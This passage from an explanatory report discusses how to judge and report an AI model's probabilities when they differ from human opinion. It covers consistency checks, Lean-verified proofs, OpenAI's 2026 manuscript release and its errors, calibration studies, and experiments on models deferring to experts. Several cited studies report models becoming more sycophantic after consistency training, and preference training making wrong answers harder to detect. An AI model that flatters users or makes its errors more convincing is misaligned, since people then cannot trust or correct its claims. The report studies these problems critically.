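| Only that graph isomorphism is in P | 0.425 | 0.3725 |
| Both claims | 0.725 | 0.7225 |

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a set of probabilities is incoherent, some other set would get a better Brier score however the questions turn out. An inconsistency in a model's probabilities therefore shows that the model could improve its score, even on questions that nobody can resolve.

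Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using consistency checks in 2023 for models that people can't grade. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records got worse over time. In 2024 Paleka and colleagues measured the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against a forecaster's inconsistent probabilities. Across the language-model forecasters they tested, this measure correlated with Brier scores once the events had resolved. Consistency can therefore predict accuracy to some degree, but a correlation across forecasters doesn't show whether a particular forecaster's 90% confidence is justified.

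The test can't detect a coherent error. If a model gives 5% to P = NP, it can give graph isomorphism 10% or 90% without breaking the rule. A model that reasons correctly from a false premise will give consistent but wrong answers to many related questions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that addresses this problem in scientific papers with two separate checks. Software verifies the steps of a derivation, and an AI reviewer judges the equation it starts from.

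In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should also train models to be consistent, since this often requires no source of truth. They would still keep a training objective based on real data or rewards, to rule out trivial solutions. For example, a model that gave 50% to every claim and its negation would never contradict itself on such pairs. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made a model more sycophantic, so that it agreed more with whatever the user believed. Once developers train a model to pass consistency checks, passing them becomes weaker evidence that it knows the answers.

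### Questions with withheld answers

Evaluators can also practice on questions whose answers are known but hidden from them. They decide which of the model's claims to trust, then compare their decisions with the answers. Burns and colleagues' idea of having third-graders supervise a strong model is a version of this.

A mathematics challenge called First Proof came close to this situation in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their current research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes them as leading experts who had solved the problems, at least a couple of which had been open for years. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and published the attempts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. OpenAI had also been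 confident about one that turned out to be wrong.

A test like this should reveal that kind of error, because OpenAI had to judge the proof before it knew what the experts would conclude. But ten problems are too few to estimate how often its confidence is misplaced. People had already solved all ten, so the test is weaker evidence about problems that nobody can solve. The weak-to-strong experiments have the same limitation.

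### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks every step. If the program accepts a proof, people have a very good reason to believe the formal statement. They still need to know that this statement matches the mathematician's or model's description of it.

Getting the statement right is hard. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI systems then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. In another seven, the audit found that the original papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial, without which the theorems were false. The paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections of this kind, or about one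 for every seven statements.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it translates. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so the theorem passed although the submitted argument was wrong.

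They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, but the Lean code needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians can trust the result but not every argument in the paper, including ones they might want to reuse.

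People can also disagree about how much a verified theorem achieves. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the theorem checked in Lean establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the proof also establishes other properties. This is one hostile critic's reading, but a proof-checking program can't settle a dispute about what the prize problem requires.

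Still, formal checking leaves people much less to check. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites another release of AI-written results in which the statements that people needed to audit were a small fraction of the verified proof. The most extreme case may be a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Liu reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked with Claude, announced it on November 20 and released it as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Nobody could read that many lines, but if the file passes independent checks, people mainly need to confirm that its final statement and definitions express the Riemann hypothesis.

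### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only some had formal proofs, so the release is an example of a model making more claims than people can check.

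OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. *Studying proof data with proof theory* puts the share at roughly 42% of the main results, based on the notes in OpenAI's repository. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) initially labelled 19 of the 38 families it looked at as having a formal proof of the main claim, but warns that these labels don't mean anyone has fully inspected all 19. OpenAI said that some results without formal proofs could contain errors, but a general warning doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular result is sound.

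Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after releasing them. It also revised 14 others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims.

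Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If an internal audit did find the error, that would be some evidence that OpenAI can catch such errors itself.

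The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only problems that someone noticed within days. The calculation for 20 claims can also be too optimistic, because it assumed that errors were independent. In this release, one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts. Twenty manuscripts that rely on each other may provide little more evidence than a few separate ones.

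Independent checking since then has been limited. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Liu describes a test of OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent looks for errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. In each of the 11 manuscripts it checked, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed. However, Liu helps develop such tools, so the account isn't disinterested, and the 11 manuscripts are only 1.5% of the total.

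The test suggests that mistakes are common, but a count of manuscripts with mistakes doesn't show how many of the main results are false. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is most concerned about the more than half that have not been verified in Lean.

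Some manuscripts are hard to check because experts can't follow them. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the major results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". This disagreement between models is just as hard to evaluate, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have found an error or may have failed to understand a stronger model's proof.

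Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model didn't solve. This would help readers judge the model's confidence, especially if OpenAI included proofs that the model had presented as correct but the company rejected. If OpenAI releases only selected attempts, readers can't tell how often the model's claimed proofs are correct.

### How people read a model's confidence

When people can't check an answer, they tend to judge it by how it sounds. In a 2025 study using models that are now outdated, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the models' own confidence brought people's judgments closer to the truth.

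Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether explanations help people detect errors. They gave 19 undergraduates answers to competition mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them.

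The difference is about four judgments out of 152 in each condition, so it could easily be chance. The study provides no evidence that explanations help, but it is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The students were also good at judging the answers unaided, so they were not facing claims beyond their ability.

An experiment with language models as judges comes closer to that position. When the judges had to respond without reasoning first, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. When they could reason first, they reached 85.0% without any explanation. Explanations therefore seem to help a judge who would otherwise be close to guessing. But the judges could solve these problems if they had time to think, and it isn't clear that explanations would also help with problems they could never solve.

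Zhu and colleagues then used model judges to compare explanations from seven models on five sets of questions. They scored each model by how often its explanations led to a correct judgment, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training on human preferences sometimes also made wrong answers harder to catch. When judges had initially accepted one small model's wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem, they recognized the error in 71.7% of cases if the model had received ordinary fine-tuning, but in only 60.2% after preference training.

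This is worrying if the results carry over to people. A better model makes fewer errors, but people may miss a larger share of them.

Making the least confident answers sound less certain hardly helped, contrary to what Steyvers and colleagues found. In most settings, making all the answers sound unsure worked just as well. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models often failed to detect their own errors, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

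Adding new information to the explanation worked better. In mathematics, another model compared several answers to the same question and rewrote the explanation to point out disagreements. This made errors easier to detect for all three models tested, but it didn't help consistently with factual questions, perhaps because a model can repeat the same false fact in every answer. Having a stronger model mark false claims in the explanation did help with facts, but that isn't possible when a model knows more than anyone who could check it.

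### The cost of refusing every unchecked departure

It may seem safest to stay with the human view until someone can check the model's claim. But this has the same effect as assuming that r is 0. If we move a fraction k of the way from the human probability h to the model's probability q, the expected Brier score improves by

(2kr − k²)(q − h)².

This depends on r only through the term 2kr, so when r is uncertain, the expected improvement depends only on the average of r. Suppose people say 60%, the model gives 90%, and r is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Moving halfway, to 75%, would worsen the score by 0.0225 if r is 0 and improve it by 0.0675 if r is 1. The average improvement is 0.0225, so not knowing r does not by itself justify ignoring the model.

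The weak point of this argument is that it depends on the average value of r. Without a relevant track record, one person may reasonably guess 0.5 and another 0.1. At 0.1, even the best adjustment improves the score by only 0.0009, so refusing to adjust does almost no harm.

Requiring models to match the human view could also delay discoveries. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Liu reports that nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument. If most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, a model that had to match their view would have called it probably true, and they would have had less reason to look for a disproof.

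A claim can be worth checking even if it is more likely wrong than right. In the earlier example where people were right on 98% of questions, only 45% of the model's dissents were correct. Checking those dissents would still reveal a human error almost half the time, compared with once in 50 questions chosen at random.

Checking takes time, and a company that publishes hundreds of claims at once leaves most of that work to others. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have started by publishing the manuscripts that Lean had verified. Mathematicians could then have begun with results less likely to waste their time, and OpenAI could still have published the rest.

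What people should do about an unchecked claim also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that leaving a harmful drug on sale is ten times as bad as withdrawing a safe one. Withdrawing the drug then makes sense if the probability that it is harmful is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If doctors estimate 2% and a model estimates 40%, an r of 0.19 is enough to justify withdrawing it. Now suppose that doctors estimate a 60% chance that a new drug is safe and the model estimates 95%. If approving a harmful drug is also ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, they should approve it only if the probability that it is safe is above 91%, which requires an r of at least 0.88. Unchecked confidence can therefore be enough to justify a precaution when it would not be enough to justify a risk.

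## What a model should report when it disagrees with people

When a model's probability differs from the human view, its developer can choose among four policies:

1. The model reports the human view.
2. The model reports its own probability.
3. The model moves its own probability toward the human one, by an amount tested on past questions.
4. The model reports both numbers, labels them, and gives the reason for the difference.

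The table has one example of each of the four cases, which differ in whether the model knows more or less than people and whether people are divided or confident. The last column combines the two probabilities using the earlier formula, h + r(q − h), where r is the reliable fraction. The human figure for dark energy comes from the 2025 poll, and the other numbers are invented.

| Claim | Human view | Model's own probability | r | Probability moved toward people |
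| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A disputed conjecture that the model can disprove | 60% | 2% | 0.95 | 5% |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 90% | 1% | 0.80 | 19% |
| Babai's algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time | 99% | 50% | 0.05 | 97% |
| Dark energy varies over time | 26% | 16% | 0.10 | 25% |

For the conjecture, the human view is the experts' average probability. In the other rows, it is the share of people who accept the claim.

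### Reporting the human view

The best argument for this policy is that people can predict and check what the model will say. Anyone with the survey can see whether the model reported it correctly, even if nobody knows the answer to the question. If a developer biased the model's reports, people could see that they didn't match the survey. The policy is also more accurate than reporting the model's own probability when r is below one half.

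The strongest objection to matching human uncertainty is that the model repeats people's errors even when it could correct them. A mathematician may spend a year trying to prove a conjecture because the model gave it a 60% chance of being true, even though the model could have shown her a disproof.

Labelling the number as a measure of public opinion helps a little. "Nine people in ten believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" would be true if a survey found it, whereas "there is a 90% chance that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" is badly wrong. But someone who wanted to know about the wall itself would probably be misinformed by either statement.

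When the model knows less than people, it may not know the human view either. The model that is guessing the running time of Babai's algorithm may be sure that experts agree on one answer without knowing which. Its best estimate of the share of experts who would say "quasipolynomial" is then about 50%, the same as its own probability that this answer is right. If it copies the way experts write, it will state a guess as a fact. A search could find the experts' answer, but the model would then know it too and have no disagreement to report.

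On dark energy, a model with no recent data would report the 16% from the Copenhagen poll. It should at least give the poll's date, so the user knows to look for a newer one.

This policy could also undermine itself. If many people take their opinions from a model, surveys of them will partly measure the model's earlier answers, so the human view will become less useful as an independent check.

### Reporting the model's own probability

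If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the user learns things from them that are missing from the human view. The user sees 2% for the conjecture and 1% for the Great Wall, both close to the truth.

But a model's stated probability is informative only if it is calibrated, and it may be far from calibrated. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (April 2025), Han, Lee and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. For comparison, they kept the answers but replaced each stated confidence with a random number in that range.

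| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Three of the models would have been better calibrated if they had picked their confidence at random. o3 had a lower error, mainly because it spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole range, but it was not significantly better than random. Han and colleagues also found no clear relation between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

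These models are now outdated, and the questions were unusually hard. Newer models can err in the opposite direction, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did when they underestimated how often biological hypotheses were supported. Users therefore can't correct for miscalibration by always trusting a model a bit less.

Even a calibrated probability can mislead when people know more than the model. If the model gives 50% for Babai's running time, the user may conclude that experts are unsure, although the number reflects only what the model doesn't know. A user told 16% for dark energy has no way to know that the model hasn't seen the latest data.

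### Moving toward people by a tested amount

This policy uses past results to set how far to trust the model. On the questions used to estimate r, no other fixed weighting of the two probabilities gives a better Brier score. In the table, the combined number stays near the model's when the model has more information and near people's when they have more. The policy worked in practice when Bridgewater blended its system's forecasts with market prices.

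It can't be used without outcomes, so it offers no help with a probability for an open conjecture that nobody can check. And even where outcomes exist, someone has to decide which past questions count as similar. For the Great Wall there are at least three reasonable choices:

| Past questions used to estimate r | r | Probability that the wall is visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements with a nearly unanimous human view | 0.44 | 51% |
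| General knowledge | 0.80 | 19% |
| Questions that a short calculation can settle | 0.99 | 2% |

These values of r are also invented, except for 0.44, which comes from the earlier example where people were right on 98% of questions. The narrowest group gives the best answer here because the question is a matter of arithmetic. A wall 10 metres wide and 384,000 kilometres away is about 10,000 times too narrow for the eye to see. But narrower groups contain fewer resolved questions, so the estimate of r is less certain.

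The estimate also goes out of date. Metaculus's bots, for example, almost caught up with its professional forecasters between mid-2025 and summer 2026. A developer still using the 2025 value of r would probably have pulled the newer bots' forecasts too far toward the human view.

A user who sees only one number also can't tell whether it has been adjusted toward people's opinion. A figure of 19% for the Great Wall claim could come from a model that is rather unsure, or from one that gave 1% before the adjustment. A user who knows that most people believe the claim may then adjust for this again. Averaging 19% with people's 90% gives about 55%, which counts people's opinion twice.

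### Reporting both

Under this policy, the user might hear the following:

- On the conjecture: "Experts give this about 60%. I give it 2%, because I have a counterexample that you can check."
- On the Great Wall: "Most people think so. I give it 1%, because the wall is about 10,000 times too narrow to see from there."
- On Babai's algorithm: "Experts know the running time, but I don't. My best guess is quasipolynomial, at 50%."
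- On dark energy: "In the latest poll I know of, 16% favored this. My estimate is also 16%, but I have seen no data since then."

If the model reports its estimate of what people believe separately from its own probability, surveys can show whether it described people correctly, and outcomes can eventually show whether its own probabilities are calibrated. The user can also tell whether the field is evenly split or the model is guessing, which isn't clear from a single figure of 50%. The model's reason for disagreeing may be more useful than either number, because a counterexample or a short calculation can settle the question without the user having to trust the model.

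The strongest objection to this policy is that it leaves the hardest part, combining the two estimates, to users who are often poorly equipped to do it. Suppose a patient hears that doctors give a drug a 2% chance of being harmful and that the model gives it 40%. The patient would need to know r to combine these, and will probably go by which explanation sounds better. Where a record exists, the developer could help by adding the tested weight: "On similar questions, outcomes have best matched an estimate about a third of the way from the doctors' to mine." Where no record exists, the user has only two numbers and a reason that may be hard to judge.

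The model must also be able to distinguish its own view from its prediction of other people's views. Even if it has learned both a fact and the common mistake about it, asking for "your own estimate" won't necessarily bring out the fact. Developers could test this on questions with known answers that many people get wrong. The numbers labelled as the human view should match survey results, and those labelled as the model's own should fit the correct answers. If both match the surveys, the model isn't reporting a separate view of its own.

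### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic comes closest to asking for both numbers. It trains its Claude models using *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how it wants them to behave. The document asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

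Claude shouldn't present the human view as its own probability, but it can report what people think if it labels the report as such. In Anthropic's example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot, and the user can still ask whether tarot works. Similarly, Claude can say how experts voted on a conjecture as long as the user understands that this is a poll. But if Claude has a disproof and cites the poll just to avoid controversy, it comes close to what Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice", which includes giving deliberately vague answers for that reason.

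Anthropic also wants Claude to be "wary of actively promoting its own views", because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its views could make opinions more alike across society. On contested political topics such as abortion, Claude should by default not share its personal opinion, but it can still say that a claim is false.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as a good reason to disagree with experts. A model that is right only 45% of the time when it disagrees with them needs support beyond its own confidence, such as a proof that people can check or a record of being right on similar questions.

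OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company updated on October 29, 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they do and don't know and help users make their own decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the firmer standards. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

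That rule is meant to prevent flattery, and it allows a model to treat expert opinion as evidence. A model may be reasoning well if it raises its probability because doctors disagree with it, but it breaks the rule if it does so because the user seems to hope for a higher number.

An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compares the new version with the old and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice.

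An older proposal would judge a model by whether its statements are true, regardless of what it believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to recognize this. Under this standard, it would be hard to excuse a model for giving the Great Wall claim a 90% chance, since it can do the arithmetic no matter how many people believe the claim. It would also be hard to excuse a model for stating a running time for Babai's algorithm without qualification when it could tell that it was guessing.

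The standard is harder to apply to the disputed conjecture. Evaluators who share the experts' view might mark a correct denial as a falsehood, at least until they check the disproof. Evans and colleagues also worried that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship.

### How models respond to human opinion now

Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Three experiments from 2026 measured how much models change their answers when the prompt mentions someone else's opinion, but none tested the leading models of late 2026.

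Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. The prompts said that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. The researchers chose this answer at random, so it was right about half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had supposedly given it.

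| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models | No opinion mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10% to 12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4% to 11% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13% to 38% |

The last column gives the range over the four models. Friends had about as much influence as other language models did. In the moral judgments, "wrong" means different from the dataset's label, which is a human opinion, so those figures are weaker evidence about the truth.

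In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their own answers. When the person was an expert, the tested models changed their answers on 7% to 13% of questions, and 81% to 95% of those changes were to the expert's answer. When the person was a friend, most changes were to the other model's answer.

These results show that the models gave experts a lot of weight, but not that they gave them too much. The models were not told that the opinions were random, and real experts are right far more than half the time. Bajaj and Tiganj measured the probabilities that one model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, assigned to answers to the reading questions. When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the log odds moved toward it by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. That would be the right adjustment for nine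 independent experts who are each right about 71% of the time. If all nine had relied on the same textbook, the odds should have risen only by a factor of about 2.4.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found that higher-ranked people generally had more influence on the answers of 11 open models, whether those people were right or wrong. The prompts added a line to multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, saying which answer a certain person thought was right. In medicine, the person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

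One small DeepSeek model answered 54.3% of a set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell to 18.7% when a physician endorsed a wrong answer and rose to 92.4% when the physician endorsed the right one. A first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by only about 2 percentage points. The model was also more confident after the physician's wrong endorsements than with no endorsement.

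Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but we can calculate from their figures when it does harm. If the physician is right a fraction p of the time, the model's accuracy is 92.4p + 18.7(1 − p) percent. This exceeds 54.3% whenever p is above 0.48, and a physician who was right 90% of the time would raise the model's accuracy to 85%, so a model this weak should defer to physicians. The greater confidence in wrong answers is more worrying, because a user who sees only the final answer is less likely to notice the error.

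The team also read the answers directly from the models' probabilities, without letting the models write out any reasoning. So the finding that reasoning models were just as easily swayed doesn't show how they would behave if they could reason before answering.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both how deference helps and how it harms. The prompts described other models' opinions rather than people's, but the trade-off is the same. Each of 23 open models answered alone, then again after reading that a group of four had all given a different answer. Resistance is how often a model kept a right answer when the group was wrong. Receptivity is how often it replaced a wrong answer with the group's right one.

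| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA, hard multiple-choice science questions | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions without options | 17.8% | 94.3% |

The models yielded to the group most often where they were least able to check an answer themselves. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between the models' accuracy and how often they adopted the group's wrong answer was −0.92. How the group presented its answer also mattered. On MMLU, models adopted the wrong answer 22.8% of the time when the group simply stated it, 18.6% when the group claimed to be certain, and 24.9% when the group gave a one-line reason.

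Hussain and Nielbo then tried five ways of wording the prompt to make the models less conformist. Every wording that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. The strongest, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. If either the model or the group is right in each disagreement, Reflection therefore helps overall only when the model is right in more than about 66% of them. One of the five, which the researchers wrote themselves, told the model to judge on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

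A fixed weight on the human view has the same limitation. Raising r for a whole class of questions makes the model keep more of its correct dissents and more of its mistaken ones. To keep more of the correct ones and fewer of the mistaken ones, the model needs evidence about which are correct.

Reasoning sometimes provided that evidence. When the models reasoned before answering, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on the MMLU subjects where an answer can be derived, such as mathematics and physics. Neither changed significantly on subjects that depend on recall. Reasoning also didn't improve both measures together on GPQA, where the models were right only 36.9% of the time and rarely completed a correct derivation. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across the datasets, so the result needs confirmation on new questions.

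For tasks where a model can derive the answer, Hussain and Nielbo recommend having it do so before it sees what the others think. The same order would suit a model that reports both its own probability and the human view. If it records its own probability before looking up the human view, what it looks up can't influence that probability, and a user who combines the two numbers won't count people's opinion twice. The model may still have absorbed the human view in training, and reordering the prompt can't undo that.
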